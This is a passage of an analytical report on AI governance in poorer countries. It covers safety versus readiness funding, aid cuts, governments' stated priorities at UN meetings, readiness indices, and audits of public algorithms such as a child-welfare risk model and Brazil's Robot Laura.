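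*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how work on present harms could be crowded out without anyone becoming less concerned about them. If a research community defines AI safety as preventing catastrophe, projects on present harms automatically lose priority, and officials seeking advice on "safety" do not consult the people who know about those harms. A safety institute whose mandate covers only advanced models will hire people who test models, even if its director is appalled by what happened to Bee in Telangana. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but do not show whether a focus on catastrophic risk affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

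### Money and specialists

Philanthropists give far more to AI safety than donors give to AI in poorer countries. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main private funders of AI safety, whose figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so in 2026. Both totals are rough, because some money is counted twice as it passes between funders, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. The largest 2026 figure, $1 billion from the American funder Coefficient Giving, covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI.

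*Enabling AI for Good*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that philanthropy and aid for socially useful AI in low- and middle-income countries have totalled very roughly 302 million dollars since 2017, or 33 million a year. The 2025 safety figure is about seventeen times that annual amount.

That ratio is only a rough guide because it compares one recent year with a long-term average that probably understates current spending on poorer countries. The 33 million also covers projects such as crop-disease apps, which may do nothing to help a ministry inspect an algorithm, so spending on institutional readiness is lower still. But the estimate excludes developing countries' own spending. India's national AI mission alone has a budget more than twice the total safety philanthropy listed for 2025.

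Public funding is less lopsided. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, Britain and Canada announced 38 million pounds for AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that supports research labs, regulation and African-language AI. The programme had begun in Africa in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars, and in 2024 the two governments added 20 million pounds to extend it to Asia and the Pacific. The 2023 and 2024 commitments total 58 million pounds, some of which continued older projects. The same governments initially gave their safety institutes a combined total of about 128 million pounds, a little over twice as much. In this programme, at least, readiness funding grew as attention to frontier risk rose.

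The programme has since funded safety work too. According to IDRC, the Canadian agency that helps run it, the newest of its twelve African labs is the first devoted to policy and governance, and works on AI safety, peace and security. The lab employs Africans to study how to govern AI in Africa, which many critics have asked for, though a critic might see its funding as money taken from readiness work.

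Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety donor, would probably not have spent its safety money on readiness instead. It grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, which recommends charities, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If it closed its AI programme, malaria prevention would be more likely to get the money than an inspectorate in Lusaka. Coefficient also commissioned the Rethink Priorities study to help decide whether to fund the conditions for useful AI in poorer countries. The researchers found no good evidence that advice to policymakers works now, though they thought it might become worthwhile in about five years. A shortage of proven projects could therefore limit readiness funding even where a donor is willing to pay.

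Work on catastrophic risk could also draw people away from readiness work, and people are harder to replace than money. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives up to $200,000 to people who leave other work for full-time jobs in AI safety or biosecurity. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations in the field, reports supporting 200 career changes. The effect on readiness depends on which jobs people leave. An engineer leaving an advertising company has no effect, but a small country loses a good deal if its only specialist in public algorithms leaves the data-protection authority. Tadepalli's move from development economics to AI safety is one possible loss, but a single case is weak evidence of a broader pattern. It would be more useful to know the previous jobs of people hired by safety institutes and grant-funded groups, and how long the posts they left stayed empty.

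### What happened when safety receded

If safety and readiness were competing at the summits, readiness should have gained when safety received less attention in Paris and New Delhi. It partly did, since work, skills and access all got more time on the agenda. Some competition for time is almost inevitable because a summit lasts only a few days. But the French and Indian governments chose their agendas for reasons of their own, and accountability and redistribution gained little from the reduced focus on safety.

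Funding is a harder test of the claim. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* reports that the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, a group of development donors, pledged $10 million around the Paris summit to help AI models handle African languages. According to IDRC, G7 leaders said later in 2025 that they intended to expand the group. Current AI's initial $400 million was not specifically for developing countries. Some new money for AI did appear, but none of these pledges was a large new fund for regulators, courts or inspectors in poor countries.

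Meanwhile, many of those institutions depend on aid, which fell by 23.3 percent from the main donor countries in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026). The OECD expects a further fall of 6.9 percent in 2026. It also reports that aid for development programmes, projects and technical cooperation fell by 26.3 percent in 2025. Core contributions to the UN system fell by 27 percent, although contributions to the World Bank and regional development banks rose (OECD, 2026).

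The OECD projects that aid for government and civil society will fall by 39.8 percent between 2024 and 2026. This is weak evidence of crowding out, although it looks like the most relevant figure because the category is the closest to state capacity. Ukraine received more than a third of this aid in 2024, and a decline in its share of the money accounts for much of the projected fall. The OECD also assumed that each donor would keep dividing its aid as it did in 2024, so the figure cannot show that donors chose to cut governance.

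Readiness funding therefore did not clearly rise as safety became less prominent, which counts against the idea that one goes up whenever the other goes down. The aid cuts could still have hidden a smaller effect. Budgets also lag behind summits, so a programme agreed in 2023 may still be paying out in 2025, and promises made in New Delhi may produce nothing measurable until 2027. The biggest problem with the test is that safety became less prominent only at the summits. Private funders expected to spend about three times as much on it in 2026 as in 2025, so anyone who thinks crowding out works through money can fairly argue that the pressure never eased.

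### Lobbying, rivalry and aid cuts

Company lobbying could explain why both agendas struggle. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute American policy largely to the technology lobby and a sympathetic administration, and they note that the industry's allies have set up political funds to help elect legislators who oppose AI regulation. A lobby that defeats a law on testing frontier models also has reason to oppose rules on automated dismissals.

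Companies may also rely on talk of catastrophe when they lobby. *What Is AI Safety?* warns of "safety-washing", in which companies discuss distant dangers while resisting effective rules. Swoboda and colleagues think this would be a reckless strategy, since frightened officials tend to regulate more. Either outcome is possible, probably depending on whether the company gets to write the rules that follow. In any case, evidence from American politics does little to explain why a ministry in Dhaka has no inspectors.

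Rivalry between states affects what poorer countries can obtain more directly than attention to catastrophic risk does. CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that American export controls aimed at China could also stop developing countries building their own systems and push them towards Chinese suppliers. Such controls help explain a shortage of chips, but they explain much less about a shortage of auditors, because auditors do not need export licences. Poor organisation is another possible cause. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) describes large funding announcements by governments and technology companies, and attributes the risk that this money will deepen inequality to unclear governance and weak coordination.

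Aid cuts are the best-supported explanation, partly because of their size. Aid fell by roughly 50 billion dollars in 2025, about ninety times what the listed philanthropists spent on AI safety that year. The United States accounted for 70 percent of the fall. The OECD attributes the cuts to pressure on public finances, geopolitical tension, defence spending and domestic priorities, and does not mention AI safety.

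Technology companies are replacing some of the lost support. In Devex's *As foreign aid falters, can AI step in?*, Maha Hosain Aziz of New York University says many have promised to train millions of people in India, South-East Asia and parts of Africa. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to teach people to use their products than to train the officials who may have to switch those products off.

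Readiness work also lost a funder around the time of the aid cuts. An earlier description of AI4D named USAID, the American aid agency, among its core funders. The American government dismantled USAID in 2025 as part of its wider retreat from foreign aid, and a later review of AI4D by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, listed USAID's involvement in the donors' group as "previous".

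## What do governments of developing countries ask for?

Governments of developing countries have stated their own priorities for AI, although critics who say that AI governance neglects these countries often speak on the governments' behalf. The governments ask mostly for access to AI, help in using it and a part in writing the rules. They disagree about how strict the rules should be, and they seem much less interested in having anyone inspect the systems they run themselves. Civil society groups ask for these inspections, and some also want bans on the most dangerous uses of AI.

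### How governments ranked their priorities in Geneva

Before the Global Dialogue, its organisers invited governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and individuals to submit views by 30 April 2026. The United Nations counts 1,532 unique submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group.

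On the submission form, respondents identified which of seven themes from the General Assembly's resolution needed urgent action: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity-building; social, economic and other implications; compatibility between countries' rules; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open software, data and models. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Transparency and oversight also ranked high, as did the social and economic implications.

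The ITU, the UN's digital technology agency, announced this ranking without giving counts or explaining how the organisers compiled it. They probably counted how many submitters chose each theme. The OECD's submission (2026) shows that the form let submitters choose up to four themes and did not ask them to rank their choices. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, chose four, including both safety and capacity-building.

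If the organisers did rank the options by how many governments ticked each one, the ranking could hide a lot of agreement. For example, if 45 of 50 governments chose capacity-building and 44 chose safety, capacity-building would rank first even though at least 39 governments chose both. The ITU also put all governments in one group, so the ranking does not show whether poorer countries answered differently from richer ones.

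The themes are also broad. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could cover a biological weapon or a faulty welfare algorithm. In a joint submission, the Indian research centre CCG and the international digital-rights coalition GNI (2026) asked the Dialogue to look beyond frontier risks and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also suggested audits and shared systems for reporting incidents, which are readiness measures. "Capacity-building" is equally broad, since a government that selects it may want chips, coding courses or inspectors. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that governments want readiness and everyone else wants protection from frontier risk.

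Governments differed more clearly over human rights in their Geneva statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those of Turkey and Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law, so governments did not divide neatly into rich and poor. The most common theme was universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access.

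### What African governments say about safety

Iluobe and Selvan based their criticism of African governments on 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also used the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union.

The researchers read every document in full and graded it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and varied for software that sorts texts by topic. For each strategy they recorded the overall tone, the emphasis on development, the attention to safety, and how specific the government was about carrying out, monitoring and enforcing its plans. They also sorted governments into three groups by their public statements. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" stress regulation and responsible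 use, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

All fourteen strategies scored "high" for emphasis on development, as did every government's public statements except Morocco's, which scored "medium". Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub.

Attention to safety varied much more. The table covers the nine countries that appear in both sets of documents, and the African Union.

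| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in public statements | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
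| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |

Four governments scored lower on safety in public statements than in their strategies, and the gap was largest for Ethiopia. Perhaps ministers leave out the risks when they hope to attract investors. But the public scores are based on 35 documents from eleven sources, or about three each, so a single cautious speech might have changed any of them.

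When these governments discuss safety, they usually mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs. They say almost nothing about increasingly capable frontier systems. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that structural risks, such as concentrated power, seem to get no attention. This slightly overstates their evidence, because they also report that Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms as problems for government, and both involve concentrated power.

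The study measures how governments present AI, which may differ from what they do. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that strategies often promise more than a state can soon deliver. They collected statements only from occasions where AI was the main subject, and left out some material because of language and translation problems. They do not report checking whether a second reader would have given the same grades. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the more engaged governments. Iluobe and Selvan expect the others to pay even less attention to safety.

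One defence of these governments is that safety is a luxury. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not even be discussing AI while people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept that a government short of clinics and power stations has reason to put those first, but they argue that a country cannot put safety off until it is richer, because disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening. They also argue that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly political, because large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

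The first reply is convincing about present harms, which many African governments already discuss, but less so about why an understaffed ministry should spend time on loss of control over AI. To make that case, Iluobe and Selvan rely more on the argument that early choices about infrastructure, standards and suppliers are hard to reverse. This is a good reason for a government to negotiate its contracts carefully, but a weaker reason to set up its own laboratory for testing frontier models.

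### What eight governments said in New York

In September 2026, Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five in 2022 (Dunya News). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from that month's meetings. Eight of the governments it covers wanted noticeably different things.

Barbados and South Africa asked to help make the rules for AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI would affect every state, so every state should have the chance to shape the rules. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, made the same demand on behalf of Africa.

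Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo put more weight on resources. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, called for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the proposed UN fund for AI capacity. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, as Lamola did when he called for Africa to process more of its own minerals. Her speech and Lamola's came closest to addressing value capture, although they concerned income from the materials used in AI hardware more than income from AI services.

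India, Nigeria and Argentina mainly wanted freedom to choose their own course. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. In New York, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivered a statement from President Bola Tinubu that included the line "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Nigeria's policy is more cautious than that speech suggests. Its AI strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risk and is one of only two that Iluobe and Selvan graded "high" on safety.

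Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further, promising not to regulate pre-emptively, to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and to offer tax incentives. India and Argentina both want freedom to act, but Jaishankar spoke of national goals and priorities, while Milei objected to any government control over innovation. Limiting liability could make it harder for people harmed by AI agents to get compensation, contrary to the aims of much of the readiness agenda.

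Pakistan responded most directly to the frontier-risk agenda. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier development seriously, provided that a few countries or companies did not use a slowdown to control access.

In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, none of the eight governments asks for inspectors, appeal bodies or protection for workers. The speakers may have raised these subjects elsewhere, since most speeches are quoted for only a sentence or two. Still, the passages suggest that the most quotable demands are about relations between states, whereas institutional readiness is largely about relations between a state and the people it governs.

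### Four kinds of country

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a paper by two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a way to understand these differences. It classifies countries by their capabilities and their governments' priorities. It judges capabilities by infrastructure, research, industry and capital, skills, and public institutions, and priorities by government strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

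| Type | Capability | Main approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Use AI for farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Agree flexible, non-binding rules with neighbours | Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Build national computing infrastructure and promote their own rules | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
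| External-embedding | Weak | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Fiji, Uruguay, most Caribbean states |

The typology fits India well and helps explain Nigeria's speech. Cai and Guan say development-first governments accept that AI has risks but resist treating AI governance as mainly about frontier-model safety and expensive compliance. The typology also helps explain Congo's support for a UN fund, because a state with little capability has more to gain from outside help.

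Barbados is harder to classify. As a Caribbean state, it would probably count as external-embedding, a type that Cai and Guan associate with taking rules from others, but Mottley demanded a role in making them. Barbados was also chosen to host the UN scientific panel's second in-person meeting, in November 2026, which suggests that a small state can have diplomatic influence without many engineers.

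Cai and Guan's capability ratings are also uneven. They put Uruguay in the weakest group and South Africa and Mexico in the strongest, although Uruguay ranks 55th in the index of government AI readiness they use, ahead of South Africa at 65th and Mexico at 77th. Their ratings combine several measures, and Mexico does better than Uruguay on innovation, but it is odd to describe Uruguay as lacking regulatory talent when its government ranks so high.

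Argentina is the biggest problem for Cai and Guan's typology. They leave it out of their table of examples, along with Pakistan and Bangladesh, and none of their four approaches matches Milei's wish for minimal regulation. They argue that capability mainly explains what governments choose, and that ideology operates within the limits capability sets. Ideology seems to explain more in Argentina, where an election could change the country's position even if its data centres and universities stayed the same.

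Cai and Guan say that countries can combine features of several types and that a classification describes a policy at one moment. They expect the Global South to form loose coalitions on particular subjects, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, rather than negotiate as a bloc. That seems plausible, because India and Congo could agree on cheaper computing while disagreeing on most other subjects. Cai and Guan also argue that inclusion depends less on seats than on whether a country can evaluate models and regulate what its government buys.

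### Do governments speak for their citizens?

Ministers decide what a country requests abroad, but they also run many of the systems that need checking. A government that uses software to remove people from welfare lists has little reason to ask the UN for help auditing it. Civil society groups have more reason to raise the subject, although they are not elected to represent the public.

Three days before the Geneva meeting, two civil society coalitions published five demands in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026):

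- End "AI extractivism", in which poorer countries supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water while others collect the wealth.
- Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries have duties but some have heavier ones.
- Hold companies accountable for harm along the supply chains for data and AI.
- Design rules for data that treat countries fairly.
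- Invest in public computing power that the whole world can use.

Some of this matches what governments want, especially on computing power, but the emphasis differs on minerals. Suminwa and Lamola presented minerals as a source of national advantage, while the coalitions are concerned with the communities that are harmed by extraction and have no say in it. A new refinery could satisfy the ministers without helping those communities. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) also asked for a way to track funding and a plan to build capacity within each country, which would make it easier to see whether governments had spent the money as promised.

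After the meeting, five coalitions, including these two, made more detailed requests in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted governments to treat AI as a human rights issue and not only a development one. They also asked for stronger regulators and oversight bodies, baseline labour standards, and a way for people to challenge automated decisions within a reasonable time. A working appeals process would have helped Bee in Telangana more than her government's access to a better model.

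The same coalitions also asked for bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI. These include mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, which governments themselves carry out, and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The coalitions therefore want parts of both agendas. The Global Digital Justice Forum cited the *International AI Safety Report* when it chose safety as a priority in its own submission.

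Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, question the request for access. They argue that the UN's work on digital technology assumes throughout that more access to AI is always desirable, and that this assumption diverts attention from who profits and whether AI works in development projects. Still, a patient whose clinic has no doctor may want that access. Aneja and Gupta also note that domestic surveillance, a subject governments have an obvious interest in avoiding, was largely missing from the Geneva discussions.

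Representative surveys would be a better guide to what citizens want than ministers or coalitions. The opinion studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Trippenbach and colleagues covered only the United States and Europe. A useful survey in Nigeria or Bangladesh would make people choose between, for example, an AI service at the local clinic, an official who can overturn a wrong decision, and protection for call-centre jobs, because most people would probably say they wanted all three if asked about each separately.

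## How well can public institutions in poorer countries use and check AI?

Most governments in poorer countries have made some commitment on AI, and many already use it in public services. Far fewer have an office that can inspect an AI system, hear complaints about it and order changes. International indices measure this gap only roughly, because they rely mainly on public documents. Audits of individual systems are better evidence, and the very few that exist suggest that skilled people can check public AI systems in these countries when someone pays them, gives them access and publishes the results.

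### What the readiness indices measure

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) gives 135 countries a score out of 100 for how responsibly their governments use and regulate AI. Researchers in each country answered a questionnaire about laws, policies and government projects between November 2023 and September 2025. Canada and Britain paid for much of the work through the AI4D programme.

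The index has five equally weighted parts, which cover inclusion, ethics and sustainability, work and skills, safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each part, government policy counts for 60 percent of the score, background conditions such as the rule of law for 30 percent, and civil society activity for 10 percent. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that seriously threaten rights. The researchers found such evidence for 35 countries, including Canada, France and Germany.

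Countries in the Global North scored 55 on average, compared with 27 for countries in the Global South. Adams and colleagues use a UN classification that puts Singapore and Saudi Arabia in the South, so the average for low- and middle-income countries alone is probably below 27.

Southern governments are writing policies quickly. Their policies covered an average of 2.5 of 17 topics in the 2024 edition and 4.7 in the 2026 edition. But 78 percent of this coverage is non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the North. A non-binding policy may advise officials to explain automated decisions, but it doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation. Much of the recent difference comes from the EU's AI Act, which accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a topic gained binding rules between the two editions. Southern countries account for nine.

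The index also measures whether governments have acted on their policies. It found evidence of action in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the South. These figures may overstate how much governments have done, because a training workshop counts as action. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops to carry out their policies, while only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation.

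The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) measures readiness for frontier risk, so it contains little about welfare software. Its writing team, mostly from institutions in Beijing, asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, grouped the answers into 22 indicators, and graded each indicator from S (best) to D.

The grading rules distinguish having a strategy from having a working regulator better than most indices do. On laws and policies, a country with only a national strategy and ethical principles gets a C. An A requires both an AI-specific law, rule or bill and a record of an authority investigating or acting against a particular AI product. On the government's own use of AI, an A requires a published inspection and evidence that officials followed its recommendations.

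Most of the 24 countries did better on laws and institutions than on technical testing. Only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Lower-middle- and low-income countries did about as well overall as upper-middle-income ones, and both groups were well behind rich countries. However, the poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so changing one country's grade on one of the four indicators for institutions would move the group's result by eight percentage points. The World Internet Conference also counts missing public evidence as a "no", so a government can appear to lack safeguards that it has but doesn't document well online.

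Oxford Insights, a British research company, ranks 195 governments in the 2025 edition of its Government AI Readiness Index. The index uses 69 indicators under six headings: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, the development and spread of AI, and resilience.

The Philippines ranked 49th in the government AI readiness index, with 57.76 points out of 100 and weak scores for infrastructure and resilience (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*). It scored highest on policy capacity, at 84.5, and scored 69.17 on public-sector adoption (Context.ph, 2026). Lebanon had a wider gap between the two, scoring 42.00 on policy capacity and 18.65 on adoption, according to Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank. Yemen scored 13.74 overall.

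These scores help locate problems. A ministry in Beirut that wants to use AI probably needs better records and more technical staff before another strategy. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* also notes that poor data limit what a government can realistically deploy. But a high adoption score doesn't show whether anyone checks the AI a government uses.

A ministry can write an AI strategy in a few months with consultants' help, but a regulator needs legal powers, a budget that survives a change of minister, and staff willing to rule against another part of the state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published just before the Geneva Dialogue, found that standard measures of capacity count inputs such as investment, training programmes and institutions. The more than 40 types of governance instrument now in use rarely include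 a way to measure whether they work. It would be more useful to count inspections, complaints that led to a changed decision, and systems that officials corrected or switched off.

### Fewer than twenty audits in ten years

Researchers have identified 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, 60 percent of them designed in the past four years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report little or no public information on which institution runs each one, how well it works or whether it is still in use. The real total is probably higher, and no similar list exists for Africa or Asia.

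By one count, fewer than twenty AI audits and assessments have been published across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, or between ten and fifteen under the strictest definition. The count includes no full audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. Three academic audits in India tested commercial face- and speech-recognition services, not the systems that Indian governments had bought. Britain had 524 firms selling services to check AI in 2024.

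The count leaves out unpublished audits and investigative journalism, such as the work on Kenya's health insurance algorithm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the count through the non-profit arm of Eticas, whose commercial arm sells audits to public and private clients. They disclose this, and anyone who knows of a missing audit can correct the count. Their interpretation of the audits deserves more caution, since Eticas carried out many of the evaluations itself.

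They report four kinds of failure from that work:

- Developers train a model to predict something convenient instead of the harm it is supposed to prevent.
- An impressive performance figure hides many errors because the event being predicted is rare.
- A model scores kinds of people who were missing from its training data.
- Bias continues after developers remove information such as ethnicity.

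All four appeared in a child-welfare system in the Southern Cone, the southernmost part of South America. A confidentiality agreement prevents the auditors from naming the country.

### From purchase to deployment

The child-welfare system scores 3.9 million children so that local offices can find those whose rights are at risk. An international institution funded it, and an academic centre on another continent helped develop it. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for social and family policy.

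When a government buys a system like this, it needs a procurement office that can ask exactly what the model predicts. This model predicted entry into a programme that separates children from their families, not risk itself. The developers chose that measure from five options because the model could predict it best. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme, perhaps because it is full, a judge decides against it, or nobody reports the case. The model therefore identified children who resembled the agency's past cases, and could overlook the same kinds of children the agency had been missing.

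A buyer can also demand test results, access for auditors and a way to end the contract. Only 26 percent of the countries that Adams and colleagues assessed have rules for fair and accountable purchasing of AI. Chile's purchasing directive guides officials from defining the problem to managing the contract, and covers bias and auditing. Brazil combines purchasing rules with an online platform that helps public bodies buy AI. A small government could copy much of this, but it would still need someone who understood the supplier's answers.

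Checking the **training data** requires a statistics office or data-protection authority that can find out who is missing from them. The child-welfare model used 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, education records and criminal records. Its developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no recorded information about their parents, from training and testing, but the system still scored these children every month.

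The developers had also removed indigenous status from the model, but it still predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for other children. Variables such as family income and place of residence can carry much of the same information because they often differ between groups. The model was less likely to flag migrant children than citizens. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so they probably appear in fewer records. The auditors recommended collecting indigenous and migrant status for testing only, because measuring disparities between groups requires knowing which group each child belongs to.

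Language can leave people out in a similar way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives an example in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A machine translation for a patient described the intravenous antibiotics they had received as "insecticides." A hospital would need local doctors who speak the language to catch such errors before patients relied on the system.

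At deployment, the most important institution is the office that acts on the results. The system sent local childhood offices in pilot municipalities monthly lists with alerts for children in the top 5 percent of predicted risk. Caseworkers need time to investigate an alert and permission to disagree with it. The UN panel warns that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve the outcome. In Telangana, officials could have overruled the false match that made Bee's family look rich, but they accepted it.

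### Why most alerts can be wrong

The child-welfare system had a reported area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This means that if someone picked at random one child who had been separated from their family and one who had not, the model would give the separated child the higher score 94 percent of the time. It does not mean that 94 percent of alerts were right. At the threshold used for alerts, the system detected 73 percent of the separated children, so a caseworker who checked only children with alerts would miss about one in four of those who had been separated.

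False alarms are the other kind of error, and they become very common when a system looks for something rare. Suppose a government tests a million children, of whom 1 percent are at risk. The test flags 90 percent of the children at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 90 percent of the others (its specificity). These numbers are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
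|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not at risk | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 108,000 | 892,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,000 flags are right, or about 8 percent. The general formula uses the share of people at risk, called the prevalence or base rate:

Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

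In this example, the share of flagged children who are actually at risk is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. If 10 percent of children were at risk instead of 1 percent, about half of those flagged by the same test would be at risk. A supplier could truthfully call the test 90 percent accurate in both cases. In the original example, a system that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate but would miss every child at risk.

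For a ministry, this is largely a question of staff. If 500 caseworkers each visited ten families a week, they would need almost 22 weeks to see every flagged child. If they first phoned each family, and the call worked as an independent second test with the same sensitivity and specificity, the list would shrink to 18,000 children, of whom 8,100, or 45 percent, would be at risk. But the calls would also wrongly rule out another 900 children who needed help. An institution with enough staff to check flagged cases carefully makes the same software much less harmful, though it cannot remove every error.

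The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to the real child-welfare system. About three in every 1,000 children experienced the separation it was trained to predict, which would be 11,700 out of 3.9 million. If the system flagged the 5 percent of these children it scored as most at risk, it would produce 195,000 alerts. With a detection rate of 73 percent, about 8,500 of these alerts would be correct, or one in 23. This is about fifteen times better than choosing children at random, so the model contains useful information. Some of the "false" alerts may concern children who needed help but never entered the programme.

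The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agency responds. Offering unneeded support wastes a visit, but an investigation may frighten the family and leave a record that raises another child's score. The model was almost nine times as likely to rate a child as high-risk if the agency had already dealt with one of the child's relatives. To find false alarms, a government needs an evaluation unit or outside auditor that can compare predictions with what later happened to the children.

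### Complaint and correction

A family can complain about a score only if it knows the score exists. Adams and colleagues surveyed rules on 17 topics and found that those requiring governments to disclose their own algorithms were the rarest, present in only 18 percent of countries. They point out that governments are more willing to demand openness from companies than to practise it themselves.

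Some middle- and low-income countries have gone further. A 2025 directive in Colombia requires public bodies to publish the purpose of an algorithm, the data it uses and who developed it. A 2024 law in Ethiopia lets people contest decisions made entirely by a machine and ask for a human to intervene. In Kyrgyzstan, a person can object to an automated decision and appeal to a regulator or a court. These rights still depend on a tribunal, ombudsman or court that can obtain the records and decide before the harm becomes permanent. They may not help someone in Bee's position much, because an official approved the result, so the state could say a human made the decision.

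**Correction** needs a body that can order changes and check that they happen, such as a regulator, a national audit office or a parliamentary committee. The child-welfare auditors delivered their report in March 2020. Their recommendations included telling caseworkers what the model actually predicts and how many children it misses. The institutions that commissioned the report never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether officials made any of the changes, and they assume the system is still running. The government had a competent audit with broad access to the data, but nobody outside could use the findings to demand a better system.

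### Robot Laura, Buenos Aires and Telangana

Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient may be getting worse. It uses vital signs such as oxygen saturation, breathing rate and blood pressure over 24 hours. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 clinics and hospitals. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it that year.

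The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital. The system predicted that 31.2 percent of men and 26.2 percent of women would die, but only 17.4 percent of men and 12.3 percent of women did. Its developers deliberately made it overpredict deaths because a missed warning can be fatal, while a false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time. The system missed only 5 to 6 percent of cases.

The system worked less well for young women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68 percent of the warnings about men were right, compared with 39 percent for women. The system was also more likely to miss young women who were in danger. The auditors recommended warning staff about this, recalibrating the system and publishing its error rates for each group. The audit used records from only one hospital, so it cannot show how the system performed at the other centres. But because the audit is public, a doctor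 elsewhere in Brazil can at least ask whether the same problem exists there.

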